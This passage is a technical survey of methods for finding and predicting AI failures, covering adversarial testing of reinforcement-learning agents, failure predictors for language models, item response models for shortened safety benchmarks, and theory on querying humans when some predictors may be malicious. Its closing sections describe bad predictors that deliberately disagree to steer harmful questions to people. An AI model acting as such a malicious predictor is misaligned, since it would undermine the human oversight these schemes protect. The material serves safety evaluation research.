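The models in the last two sections made enough mistakes for a predictor to learn from. Uesato and colleagues tested simulated humanoids that were supposed to stay standing, and the typical one fell once in 110,000 episodes, where an episode is one run from a given starting pose. Training took fewer than 300,000 episodes, and another 300,000 random ones would have less than a 95% chance of including at least one fall. An evaluator who ran far fewer would probably conclude that the humanoid never falls. Even 300,000 would supply only two or three failures,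 on average, to train a predictor on.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The training log contains many more failures, because earlier versions of the agent failed more often. Uesato and colleagues used it to train a predictor f(x, θ) of the chance of failure, where x is the starting condition and θ describes how far the agent's training had progressed and, for the humanoid, how much random noise its actions contained. They left out data from the start of training, when the agent failed very often.

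They explain why this can work with a simplified case in which the failure probability is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ).

The factor g measures how dangerous a starting condition is, and h measures how prone a version is to failure. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, the predictor learns g about 100 times faster from its episodes. The predictor still has few examples for learning the final version's h, but an error in h multiplies every prediction by the same number. This doesn't change the ranking of starting conditions, and a search uses only the ranking. In risk estimation, the number cancels out when the evaluator scales the selection probabilities to add up to 1.

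Real agents don't fit this formula exactly. The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not enough if the two sets of failures look nothing alike, as they might if someone had optimised the final agent against the predictor.

Later data show that agents can change a lot during training. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran recorded starting conditions with the final versions of three other agents. About 60% of the recorded failures did not recur for a parking agent and a humanoid, and about 40% did not recur for a driving agent. Part of this is chance variation between attempts, but an old failure is still often a poor test of the final agent, even if the log as a whole shows which conditions are dangerous.

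### Finding the first failure

Uesato and colleagues draw n starting conditions at random, run the agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and draw a fresh set if the agent succeeds. Running the agent repeatedly from the single most dangerous starting condition would be the fastest search with a perfect predictor, but a learned predictor may be wrong about which condition that is. They used n = 10,000 for the humanoid and n = 1,000 for a second task, in which an agent drives a simulated car round tracks of random shape and fails if it hits a wall.

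Across five agents per task, the search took a median of 5 episodes to find a crash, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, the search took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, and random testing took 110,000. In computing time, finding a fall took 6 minutes with the search, or about 76 minutes including training the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

A simpler method is to replay the starting conditions that caused failures during training. For the humanoid, replay took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but it found none for one of the five agents, which had learned to handle all of its old failures. Replay also found no crashes in driving. The developers had trained the driving agent on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, a form of adversarial training that cut its failure rate about twentyfold. Fewer than 20 of the training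 tracks available for replay could also occur in the test, and none of them caused a crash. The predictor, trained on the same log, still found crashes within a few episodes, so what it learned on the harder tracks carried over to ordinary ones. Training on harder tracks improved the agent's driving but did not reward it for misleading the predictor.

### Estimating the failure rate

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate how often each agent fails, with the square-root sampling rule and importance weights. They counted the episodes needed for the estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Using the predictor reduced the number from 11,000 to 750 in driving and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. They measured the true rates on 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid.

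They take this as evidence of good coverage, because badly underrated failures would have made the estimates erratic. But a factor of three is a loose standard. If the predictor had overlooked half of the risk, most estimates would have been near half the true rate, and the test would have counted them as correct. (They also tried narrower and wider margins, and the predictor beat random testing at each.)

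The paper mentions several safeguards against overlooked failures. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the chance of failure. For the humanoid, the predictor compares each starting pose with the 32 most similar poses in the log. If none is close, its output moves towards one half, about 55,000 times the agent's failure rate, so unfamiliar poses are likely to be tested. Neither safeguard helps with a pose that closely resembles many recorded successes but still fails. For such cases, the paper suggests running the random estimator in parallel, which needs enough episodes to include several failures.

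The same estimates can help a developer choose which version of an agent to release. Among 50 versions of the humanoid, random testing found no failures in 36, even with more episodes than training had used, so it could not rank those 36. Testing with the predictor identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would choose. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

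### Many failures of the same kind

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) repeated the search on a parking agent, a humanoid and a driving agent, with 100 tests per method. It also tried two searches that start from a past failure and alter it step by step to raise the predicted chance of failure. Hill climbing alters one test at a time, while a genetic algorithm alters and recombines a population of tests.

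The researchers recorded how the agent moved in each failure and grouped similar movements into clusters to see whether the failures differed. The second-to-last column of the table shows the share of clusters in which a method found at least one failure. The last column shows how evenly the method's failures were spread across clusters, from 0% (all in one cluster) to 100% (spread equally).

| Search method | Failures, parking | Failures, humanoid | Failures, driving | Clusters found, driving | Evenness, driving |
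|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 0% |
| Best of many random candidates (Uesato and colleagues) | 13 | 1 | 5 | 75% | 38% |
| Hill climbing from past failures | 13 | 3 | 11 | 100% | 87% |
| Genetic algorithm from past failures | 27 | 4 | 42 | 70% | 13% |

Uesato and colleagues' procedure did well in parking and driving but no better than random testing on this humanoid. The genetic algorithm found by far the most driving failures, 42, but nearly all of them were in the same cluster. A developer trying to fix the agent would probably learn more from the 11 failures that hill climbing found.

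In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) changed the genetic algorithm to reward tests for being unlike those already chosen, as well as for being likely to fail. The changed algorithm found up to 83% more distinct failures in driving and up to 40% more in parking.

Biagiola and Tonella also tested agents trained in easier environments, which left only 17 recorded failures in parking and 13 in driving. With so few failures to learn from, they trained the predictor on how close each episode came to failure, measured, for example, by how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. Hill climbing with this predictor found 3 failures in parking, 12 for the humanoid and 10 in driving, while replaying old failures found 1, 1 and 2.

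### Simulating the episode before running it

Those predictors estimate the chance of failure directly from the starting condition. DreamTest, the method of Xu and colleagues, instead uses every step in the training log to learn a model of how the agent acts and how its surroundings respond. Given a new starting condition, it simulates several episodes in this model. For each episode, it multiplies the predicted chance of failure at each step by the predicted chance that the episode ends there, then adds up the products. It averages these sums across episodes to estimate the chance of failure.

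Xu and colleagues measured ranking quality by the chance that a predictor gives a random failing test a higher score than a random passing one, so guessing would get 0.50. On tests like those in training, DreamTest scored 0.82 in parking, 0.80 for the humanoid and 0.83 in driving, while the best of five earlier predictors scored 0.71, 0.76 and 0.73. They then changed the distribution of tests. DreamTest's score stayed at 0.81 for cars that started outside the usual area, but fell to 0.63 for parking slots it had never seen, where an older predictor did just as well. It scored 0.77 to 0.78 for more extreme humanoid poses and 0.75 for more winding roads. The ranking held up under most of these shifts, though the researchers did not choose them to make it fail.

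With 50 tests per run and the best search method for each task, an ensemble of ten DreamTest models found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. The best combinations of other predictors and search methods found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, although the humanoid difference could be due to chance. Unlike earlier comparisons, these counts exclude exact repeats of failures in the training log.

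Most of the failures a search finds can be repeats of recorded ones. In driving, DreamTest with a genetic algorithm produced 36.8 failures per run, of which 33.0 were repeats. The new failures covered an average of only 1.1 clusters. Ranking 3,000 random roads and testing the top 50 found new failures in 4.8 clusters. Xu and colleagues suggest that the predictor identified the dangerous region around each old failure so precisely that the genetic algorithm never left it. Less accurate predictors covered more clusters with that algorithm, perhaps because their noisier scores let the search move to other regions.

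### Language models: learning from other models' failures

Outside evaluators of a language model rarely have its training log, but they can often get other models' results on the same questions. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses such results to build a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each question a predicted score and an uncertainty. If the same models tend to fail two questions, a failure on one raises the predicted chance of failure on the other. For questions that no model has answered yet, the method uses text similarity instead.

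To search an existing pool, ProEval keeps the questions that the target will probably fail and picks the one with the most uncertain prediction. This steers the search away from near-copies of failures it has already found. To go beyond the pool, ProEval shows several probable failures to another language model and asks for a new, harder question with the same features. A further variant also assigns the new question a topic, favouring topics that have produced failures or that it has rarely tried.

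In each run, Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 questions written by Gemini 3 Pro. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Source of questions | Failure rate, StrategyQA | Failure rate, GSM8K | Questions to first failure, StrategyQA | Questions to first failure, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
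| Pool, at random | 17.3% | 7.0% | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| Pool, probable failures | 48.0% | 30.0% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| New, no guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% | 3.7 | 27.0 |
| New, based on random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% | 4.3 | 27.3 |
| New, based on probable failures | 40.3% | 27.7% | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| New, based on probable failures, assigned topic | 26.0% | 31.3% | 4.3 | 3.3 |

On the mathematics problems, choosing examples by predicted failure raised the failure rate more than fourfold over random examples with the same instructions, so the increase came from the predictions. On StrategyQA, the writer did well without guidance and outperformed the version with assigned topics. When the target was GPT-5, however, it failed on 18.9% of StrategyQA questions written with assigned topics, compared with 5.1% of those written without them.

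The writer's answers served as the answer key, so a mistake in the key could create a false failure or hide a real one. The researchers solved 80 of the new questions themselves and found that the key was right for 90%. In this small sample, five of the eight errors in the key hid a real failure because the target had made the same mistake, and one created a false failure because the target had answered correctly.

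It is less clear how much the other models' results helped the search. The table's guided rows use a standard text embedding, a list of numbers that represents a question's meaning. Tuning the embedding on other models' results lowered the failure rate in five of six comparisons. Those results helped more clearly when Huang and colleagues estimated the target's overall error rate. With labels for 1% of StrategyQA, using other models' results on the same questions gave an estimate off by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for random sampling. On four benchmarks, this approach needed 8 to 65 times fewer labels than the other methods tested to get within one percentage point.

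These gains depend on learning from suitable models, much as Uesato and colleagues' method depends on weaker versions of the model failing in related ways. Learning from unsuitable models could increase the estimation error up to a hundredfold. ProEval therefore groups models that behave alike and gives no estimate if the target's group contains fewer than three models.

### Predicting failures in words

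A prediction of failure can also be a written description of a model's weaknesses. In *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) give an evaluator, itself a language model, some questions that the target model answered correctly and some it got wrong, along with the target's reasoning. The evaluator writes a hypothesis about the target's weaknesses, such as trouble with long contract clauses that contain several exceptions, and then a new question to test it. It uses the result to revise the hypothesis.

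A second model checks that each question is valid and difficult, and rejects 40% to 70% of them. A filter removes another 20% to 50% for being too similar to earlier questions. In a check of 20 questions based on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the majority of 20 human reviewers agreed with the second model on every question, though individual reviewers agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

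On contract questions, the evaluator wrote harder questions when it knew which answers had been wrong, and even harder ones when it saw the reasoning behind those answers. On forecasting, the score measured how badly a model's probabilities contradicted one another. The new questions produced about twice as much inconsistency as the original set, and a stronger evaluator nearly doubled GPT-4o's inconsistency score again, from 0.33 to 0.62. Questions written for strong models were usually hard for weaker ones too, which means many of the weaknesses were not unique to the target model.

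These results do not measure how often the target fails in ordinary use. Importance weights cannot correct for the choice of hard questions here, because the probability that a newly written question would appear in a random test is unknown. ProEval's new questions have the same problem, so their failure rates measure only how well the search works.

### Why a quick first failure says little about the rest

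These studies measure success in four main ways. The measures can give very different results, as in the first example, where the hospital used all fifty labels on children's doses.

| Measure | The hospital's result | What the predictor has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Tests until the first failure | About 1 | One group of likely failures |
| Number of failures found | 45 | One large group of likely failures |
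| Kinds of failure found | 1 of 4 | Some failures of every kind |
| Share of all failures found | 45 of 140, or 32% | Nearly all failures |

Selecting only the highest scores makes the gap wider. Suppose an input scores higher than a fraction u of random inputs. In Uesato and colleagues' search it has n chances of being drawn, but the agent runs on it only if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower. Compared with random testing, its chance of a test is therefore multiplied by

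n uⁿ⁻¹.

With n = 1,000, this is above 1 only for the top 0.7% of inputs. An input that scores higher than 99% of the others is tested only 4% as often as under random testing, and one with a middling score is almost never tested. Making n ten times larger reduced the median number of episodes needed to find a failure from 5 to 3 in driving and from 33 to 11 for the humanoid. But it also makes failures with lower scores harder to find, because fewer inputs are tested more often than under random testing. Only the top 0.09% are at n = 10,000, and only the top 0.01% at n = 100,000.

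Counting kinds of failure is only a partial remedy, because the clusters come from failures that the tested methods found. A kind that every method missed does not lower any method's coverage. The number of clusters also depends partly on the number of failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes an automated search for language model failures, reports a correlation of 0.86 between a model's average error rate and its number of failure clusters. Some of that correlation could arise because more failures fill more clusters.

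To measure the share of failures found, researchers need a much more thorough test to compare against. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, used 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. They sampled five responses to each prompt from two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and trained a predictor on the results and the prompt text. Their more thorough test, a separate run with 150 responses per prompt, then showed which of the apparently safe prompts could produce an unsafe response.

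For Qwen, the share of unsafe responses was 7.5% in both runs, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Five responses per prompt were enough to measure the overall failure rate but missed about half of the prompts that could fail.

Among prompts with no failure in the first run, the 10% that the predictor scored highest were 2.5 times as likely as average to fail later for Qwen and 1.9 times as likely for Gemma. A simple rule that picked the prompts most similar to known failures did almost as well, at 2.4 and 1.7 times. Testing the predictor's top 10% would uncover 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for the same number of randomly chosen prompts. The rest were on prompts with lower scores, and Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score does not establish that a prompt is safe.

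## Records of many models: predicting a new model's errors from those of others

Evaluators often have a table of results from many earlier models, with a row for each model and a column for each test item. An error predictor fitted to this table, like ProEval's, can often estimate a new model's overall score from its results on a small fraction of a benchmark. There is much less evidence that such a predictor can locate the new model's failures.

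When a new question adds a column to the table, the predictor has to infer from the question's content whether a known model will fail it. When a new model adds a row, the predictor has to infer how the model will do on most questions from its answers to a few.

### New questions for a known model

For their PredictaBoard benchmark, Pacchiardi and colleagues gathered the results of 41 language models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They trained twelve assessors for each model, combining four ways of turning a question's text into numbers with three kinds of classifier. Each assessor learned only from its own model's results, so the experiment does not test transfer between models.

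The main measure is the share of questions that an evaluator can accept at a given error tolerance. The evaluator accepts questions in order, starting with those the model is predicted most likely to answer correctly, as long as the error rate among the accepted questions stays within the tolerance. Suppose a model answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly and the tolerance is 20%. With a perfect assessor, the evaluator could accept those 750 and another 187 that the model gets wrong, or 94% of the questions. At a tolerance of 5%, the share would be 79%. If the assessor's predictions were random, the error rate would stay near 25% however many questions the evaluator rejected, so the evaluator could accept almost none. A model that always fails scores zero on this measure, even though its failures are perfectly predictable.

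The most accurate model, a version of GPT-4o, answered 75% of the questions correctly. The best pairs of model and assessor did well at a tolerance of 20%, but the share of accepted questions fell sharply at 10% and was close to zero for every assessor below 5%. Most assessors ranked questions little better than guessing. The best had about a 70% chance of ranking a random success above a random failure, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 reasoning questions that the assessors had not trained on.

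For one of the best pairs, the model's failures that the assessor missed most confidently were on short questions, many of which looked easy. The successes it least expected were on very long questions, often about law or engineering. Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute these wrong predictions to the model because the assessor's estimates seem reasonable. But a search for failures guided by this assessor would skip the easy-looking questions that the model gets wrong.

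In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe each question by what it demands. They wrote 18 rating scales, including ones for logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and how unusual the question is. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, from 0 to "5 or above". A 19th number measures how hard the answer is to guess. For each of 15 target models, they trained a random forest to predict success from these 19 numbers.

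On new questions from familiar tasks, the forests ranked a success above a failure with a probability of 0.84, averaged over targets with more weight on the more accurate ones. This fell to 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks, where the drop was largest for reasoning models. A language model fine-tuned on the question text matched the forests on familiar tasks but reached only 0.79 on new tasks and fell sharply on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 GPU hours per target, while training a forest took four seconds, not counting the time to produce the ratings. A simple text-based assessor scored 0.81 on the familiar tasks, well above the best score in PredictaBoard, so these questions are probably easier to predict than PredictaBoard's, perhaps because they come from benchmarks that vary widely in difficulty.

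When the loss is more than pass or fail, the evaluator must also choose which loss the assessor learns to predict. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) studied this choice in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, using 20 tabular datasets and up to 255 versions of tree-based models on each. They trained one assessor on all the versions together, giving it a description of the model along with each input.

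Assessors usually predicted squared error better when they were trained on a logistic error, which levels off for large mistakes, and their predictions were converted to squared error afterwards. With boosted trees as the assessor, this method won on eight more of the ten regression datasets than it lost on. Outliers may explain this, since squaring large errors lets a few extreme cases dominate the assessor's training. Training on signed errors and then dropping the sign did worse, because the predictions tended towards zero. The comparison covered only how well the assessors ranked errors, so the converted predictions, like those of Yoo and Kweon's predictor, would need rescaling before use in the square-root sampling rule.

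### Ability minus difficulty

*Item response models*, which come from the design of school and university exams, are the simplest predictors that transfer from past models to a new one. Each model has an ability θ, each item has a difficulty b, and the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. Many versions multiply the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b, by a number a, the item's *discrimination*, which is large when the item sharply separates strong models from weak ones. The evaluator fits the item parameters to the table of past results, keeps them fixed and estimates the new model's ability from its first answers.

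*Adaptive testing* then selects the item that gives the most information about the ability, where

information = a² P (1 − P).

Suppose the pool has two items, both with a = 1, and their difficulties are 0 and 3. The evaluator assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the first estimate of the model's ability is 0. At that ability, the model would pass the easier item with probability 50% and the harder one with probability 4.7%, so the items' information is 0.25 and 0.045. The evaluator therefore runs the easier item. A pass raises the most probable ability to 0.40, and a failure lowers it to −0.40. The model would most likely have failed the harder item, which would have lowered the estimate by only 0.05. After a pass on the easier item, the harder item's information rises to 0.064, but an item with a difficulty near 0.40 would be better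 if the pool had one.

This rule favours items the model has an even chance of passing, so the plain pass rate on the selected items tends towards 50% for weak and strong models alike. To estimate the full score, the evaluator must combine the observed results with the predicted probabilities for all the other items. As with active surrogate estimation, any average error in those predictions biases the estimate.

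### How much testing the records save

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted item response models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then used adaptive testing to follow six other models through training, and checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With ten adaptively chosen items, the predicted rank was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for the pass rate on random items. With 500 items, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1. Scoring random items by estimated ability instead of pass rate reduced the error to 14.1 with ten items and 8.4 with 500, so adaptive selection made little difference to the ranks once there were many items. It did more to keep scores steady during training. On MMLU, adaptive testing beat random testing on both rank prediction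 and steadiness with a fiftieth of the items.

Adaptive selection also picked fewer questions with wrong answer keys. A set of 100 questions chosen adaptively from MMLU contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in a random set. Mislabelled questions usually have low discrimination, so adaptive selection rarely picks them. For the same reason, it rarely picks correctly labelled questions that strong and weak models fail equally often, even though these may reveal real failures.

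In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the method to six safety benchmarks. In each trial they held out ten models and compared the models' ranking on a few items with their ranking on the full benchmark. The table shows how many adaptively chosen items were needed for the rank correlation to first reach 0.90, and the correlation for the same number of random items.

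| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | 0.97 |

Adaptive testing uses fewer items than the full benchmark, with reductions ranging from about 950-fold on AIR-Bench to fivefold on SimpleSafety. Much of the AIR-Bench reduction would be possible without a predictor, since 38 random items gave a correlation of 0.93. Random choice did as well as adaptive choice on HarmBench and clearly better on SafetyBench, where it reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items. Adaptive testing on SafetyBench had reached only 0.82 when the researchers stopped at 3,000 items.

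A correct ranking also gives little information about where a model fails. Six AIR-Bench prompts may be enough to rank ten models, but Broadwater and Broadwater found 1,554 prompts in the same benchmark that could get an unsafe response from a single small model.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and concluded that no reduction is safe for all benchmarks. The number of items needed depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect, and separating two models with close scores may take almost the full benchmark. A short version that preserves the overall ranking can still put two such models in the wrong order.

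### Agents

The savings matter most for agents, which are expensive to run. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, had unusually good records for a data-analysis agent at Meta. Its developers ran a 519-question benchmark 574 times over 52 days, and each run took about three hours. She and Lin fitted their predictors to the first 28 days of runs and tested them on the rest.

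With 200 questions, adaptive testing estimated the full pass rate with an average error of 1.03 percentage points, compared with 1.79 for random questions. Methods that grouped questions by their past results and tested one from each group did worse than random choice with the same number of questions. The company adopted a simpler method, a fixed set of questions spread evenly over the range of difficulty. This method was less accurate than the best adaptive method, but it worked for five other families of agents without refitting.

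She and Lin also tried reusing old results. They counted a question as passed without running it if recent versions of the agent had mostly passed it, and as failed if those versions had consistently failed it. This left an error of 1.54 points even when they ran the agent on 69% of the questions, while running it on a random 67% left an error of 0.93 points. Some of the error probably comes from rounding, because a question that the agent passes 90% of the time counts as a certain pass. An item response model avoids this by predicting a probability.

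Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, set a harder test by excluding every past system built on the same model family as the target. They used 107 systems on SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) and 65 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks). The table shows the average error of the estimated score in percentage points. Guessing the past systems' average score, without running the target, gave errors of 13.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 15.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

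| Estimate | SWE-bench, 1 task | SWE-bench, 5 tasks | SWE-bench, 20 tasks | Terminal-Bench, 1 task | Terminal-Bench, 5 tasks | Terminal-Bench, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, random tasks | 44.2 | 17.5 | 8.2 | 39.6 | 16.4 | 7.3 |
| Plain average, adaptive tasks | 38.0 | 15.1 | 7.2 | 36.0 | 12.4 | 13.2 |
| Item response model, random tasks | 12.7 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 13.7 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
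| Item response model, adaptive tasks | 8.0 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Item response model and traces, adaptive tasks | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 3.7 |

On Terminal-Bench, the plain average over adaptively selected tasks was less accurate with 20 tasks than with five, because it treats the selected tasks as a random sample. On the same tasks, the item response model had less than a third of the error.

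The method in the last row also uses *traces*, the records of what an agent did at each step. A language model summarises each trace under six headings, such as how the agent found the relevant code and whether it tested its change. The method compares the target's summaries with those of past systems and predicts a score from the systems the target most resembles. The trace-based prediction doesn't require grading the target's work, so it would be useful where expert labels are the main cost. It helps most when the target has run only one or a few tasks.

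All of these estimates become less reliable when there are few records. With five random SWE-bench tasks, reducing the number of past systems from 107 to 20 raised the error of the combined method from 6.3 to 8.1 points. With 20 past systems and 20 tasks, the item response model did better without the traces.

### Does a new model fail where its predecessors did?

An item response model with a single ability parameter makes the strong assumption that any two models with the same ability are equally likely to fail any given item. Suppose it predicts failures on 30 of 100 items, and the target model instead fails 30 others. The estimated score is correct, but a search that tests only the 30 predicted items would find none of the failures. The adaptive-testing experiments above measured scores and rankings, so their success does not show that the predictions identify which items a model will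 fail.

Some evidence suggests that models of similar overall strength fail on different test cases. In She and Lin's data, modelling each version of the agent with several abilities instead of one reduced the error at 100 questions from 2.92 to 1.97 points. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with several abilities. Spagliardi and colleagues suspect that safety is not a single trait, because a model can refuse direct requests for harmful help and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in its input.

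Johnson and Helm's results are encouraging for predicting the total scores of models from another family. Spagliardi and colleagues chose their held-out models at random, so many probably had close relatives among the models used for fitting. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about predictions for models from an unfamiliar family.

A new model's errors are harder to predict when it is stronger than the past models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no past model solved all receive the same maximum difficulty. Adaptive testing quickly moves a stronger model to those items but cannot rank them by difficulty, so the evaluator has to keep refitting the item parameters with newer models. Ling and colleagues cite a study in which random sampling remained competitive when new models were much better than the old ones.

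An item that every past model passed provides almost no information, so adaptive testing will rarely select it. In building their fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues removed items on which about 99% or more of the models behaved alike. If a new model failed one of those items, the shortened test could not detect it.

A model that has trained on the test items also breaks the assumption, because it passes items that its ability would not predict. Zhou and colleagues include their scale for unusual questions partly because a model is more likely to have memorised common ones. But the scale cannot establish which questions a particular model has seen. In an item response model, passes on memorised items raise the tested model's estimated ability, and therefore its predicted chance of passing every other item. Comparing the estimate with the full benchmark score may not reveal the problem,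 because memorisation inflates that score too. Newly written questions would reveal it, but they have no past results, so the evaluator would have to predict their difficulty from their content. Those predictions are least accurate for questions unlike those in the records.

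## Theory: choosing tests when the model's errors are adversarial

An error predictor gives no protection against target failures that lie where its scores are lowest, like the 20 overlooked failures in the 1,000-test example. To guard against such failures, an evaluator has to consider every model that could have given the same answers so far. This gives strong guarantees when those models form a short list or a simple family. If the target could be any model, choosing tests cleverly gives no better guarantee than choosing them at random.

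### One human answer a day

In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, Paul Christiano considers a target model that imitates human answers to 100,000 questions a day. A person can answer only one of those questions each day, and the target learns from that answer. A day is bad if any of the target's answers is unacceptable. The aim is to choose the daily question so that there are as few bad days as possible, given that the errors may be in the worst possible places.

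Christiano measures the target's answers by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the target gave to the person's actual answer. He assumes that the target learns well. Specifically, he assumes that some model always gives acceptable answers, and that over any sequence of training questions the target's total loss is at most 10 bits higher than that model's. This excess is the target's *regret*. If the expected excess over a day's questions is below 1 bit, the target's answers that day are acceptable too.

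On a bad day, the expected excess is at least 1 bit, spread in some unknown way over 100,000 questions, so a question chosen at random has an average excess of at least 1/100,000 of a bit. Since the total can't exceed 10 bits, there can be up to 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days, which is more than 2,700 years.

Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000. Suppose that the same questions come up every day and that 1,024 models are equally likely to be right, which corresponds to a regret of 10 bits. Each model differs from the majority on exactly one question, and that question is different for each model. The target follows the majority, so it gets one question wrong every day until the person answers the one on which the correct model differs. Any other answer rules out at most one model, so the search can take about 1,000 days.

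If the target works from an explicit list of hypotheses, the person can achieve roughly this figure by always answering the most disputed question. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses that each give definite answers, and one is correct. If the remaining hypotheses agree on all of a day's questions, their answers are right because the correct hypothesis is among them, so the day is good. If they disagree on any question, the person's answer rules out at least one of them, so at most 999 days can have a disagreement. This limit no longer depends on the number of questions per day.

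A neural network has no such list to inspect, but one could ask the target to predict which questions it will answer badly. If the prediction is right, the person's answer corrects a real error. If the prediction is wrong, the target still learns something about where its errors are, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. However, the useful errors are those the good-enough model would not make, and the target's outputs don't identify them. Two questions, like the coin toss and the word *kichwa*, can have the same expected loss even though training could help with only one of them. Christiano found no standard active-learning score that solves this problem in the worst case.

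He also describes a harder version with a separate question for every string of up to 100 bits, which makes more than 10³⁰ questions. To count the 100-bit primes, for example, a person might ask the system how many begin with 0 and how many begin with 1, and the system would split those questions further. If the target would answer one of these questions badly and can predict that it will, the error affects the answer to the original question, even though nobody asks the question it would get wrong.

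### Asking only when predictors disagree

If a system seeks out the most disputed question, a malicious predictor could deliberately disagree on a strange question that would do harm if put to a person. Jessica Taylor's proposal, *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, therefore uses only questions that come up naturally. There are n predictors, one of them good, and the system answers each question before seeing the next. If the predictors with good past scores roughly agree, the system gives their shared answer. If they disagree significantly, it asks the person, uses that answer and updates the scores.

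If the person's answers are definite, each request rules out at least one predictor, so n − 1 requests are enough. Taylor hoped the general bound would not be much worse. But the system has to wait for the person whenever the predictors disagree, which may happen at a bad moment. In Christiano's scheme, the person answers once a day. Taylor suggests looking for disputed questions in advance, using a deliberately weak search that never examines the predictors' internals, so that a bad predictor has little influence over what the person sees.

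*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves guarantees for a similar rule when answers are partly random. Its imitator considers the most probable models of a human demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks for help with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions 70% and 30% and another gives them 50% each, the imitator takes the first action 50% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and asks for help 20% of the time. The chance of asking falls towards zero, while events that would be unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator.

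In a toy example with about half a million candidate models, the imitator recommended restaurants to clients who would quit if the recommendations looked wrong. It requested help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. No client quit in any of 20 runs. The proof requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidates.

Commenting on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Cohen's online announcement of the paper, Christiano constructed a hard case for this approach. There are N hypotheses and N decisions. On one unknown decision, all the bad hypotheses support the same catastrophic action. On every other decision, a single bad hypothesis disagrees with the right action. The system can't tell when the lone disagreeing hypothesis is correct, so it has to ask all N times.

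Vanessa Kosoy replied with a rule for yes-or-no decisions that needs far fewer requests if harmful hypotheses are rare. Let δ be the least prior weight that the true hypothesis could have, and ε the most that all harmful hypotheses could have together. The system acts without help only if one answer leads the other by more than ε in remaining weight, or if no surviving hypothesis supports the other answer. A lead larger than ε would still be a lead without the harmful hypotheses. At first, each request removes about half of the remaining weight. Later requests each remove at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, so the total is about

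log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε at 1% and δ at 0.1%, that is about 17 requests, ignoring constants. In Christiano's hard case, ε is close to 1, so the formula gives about N again.

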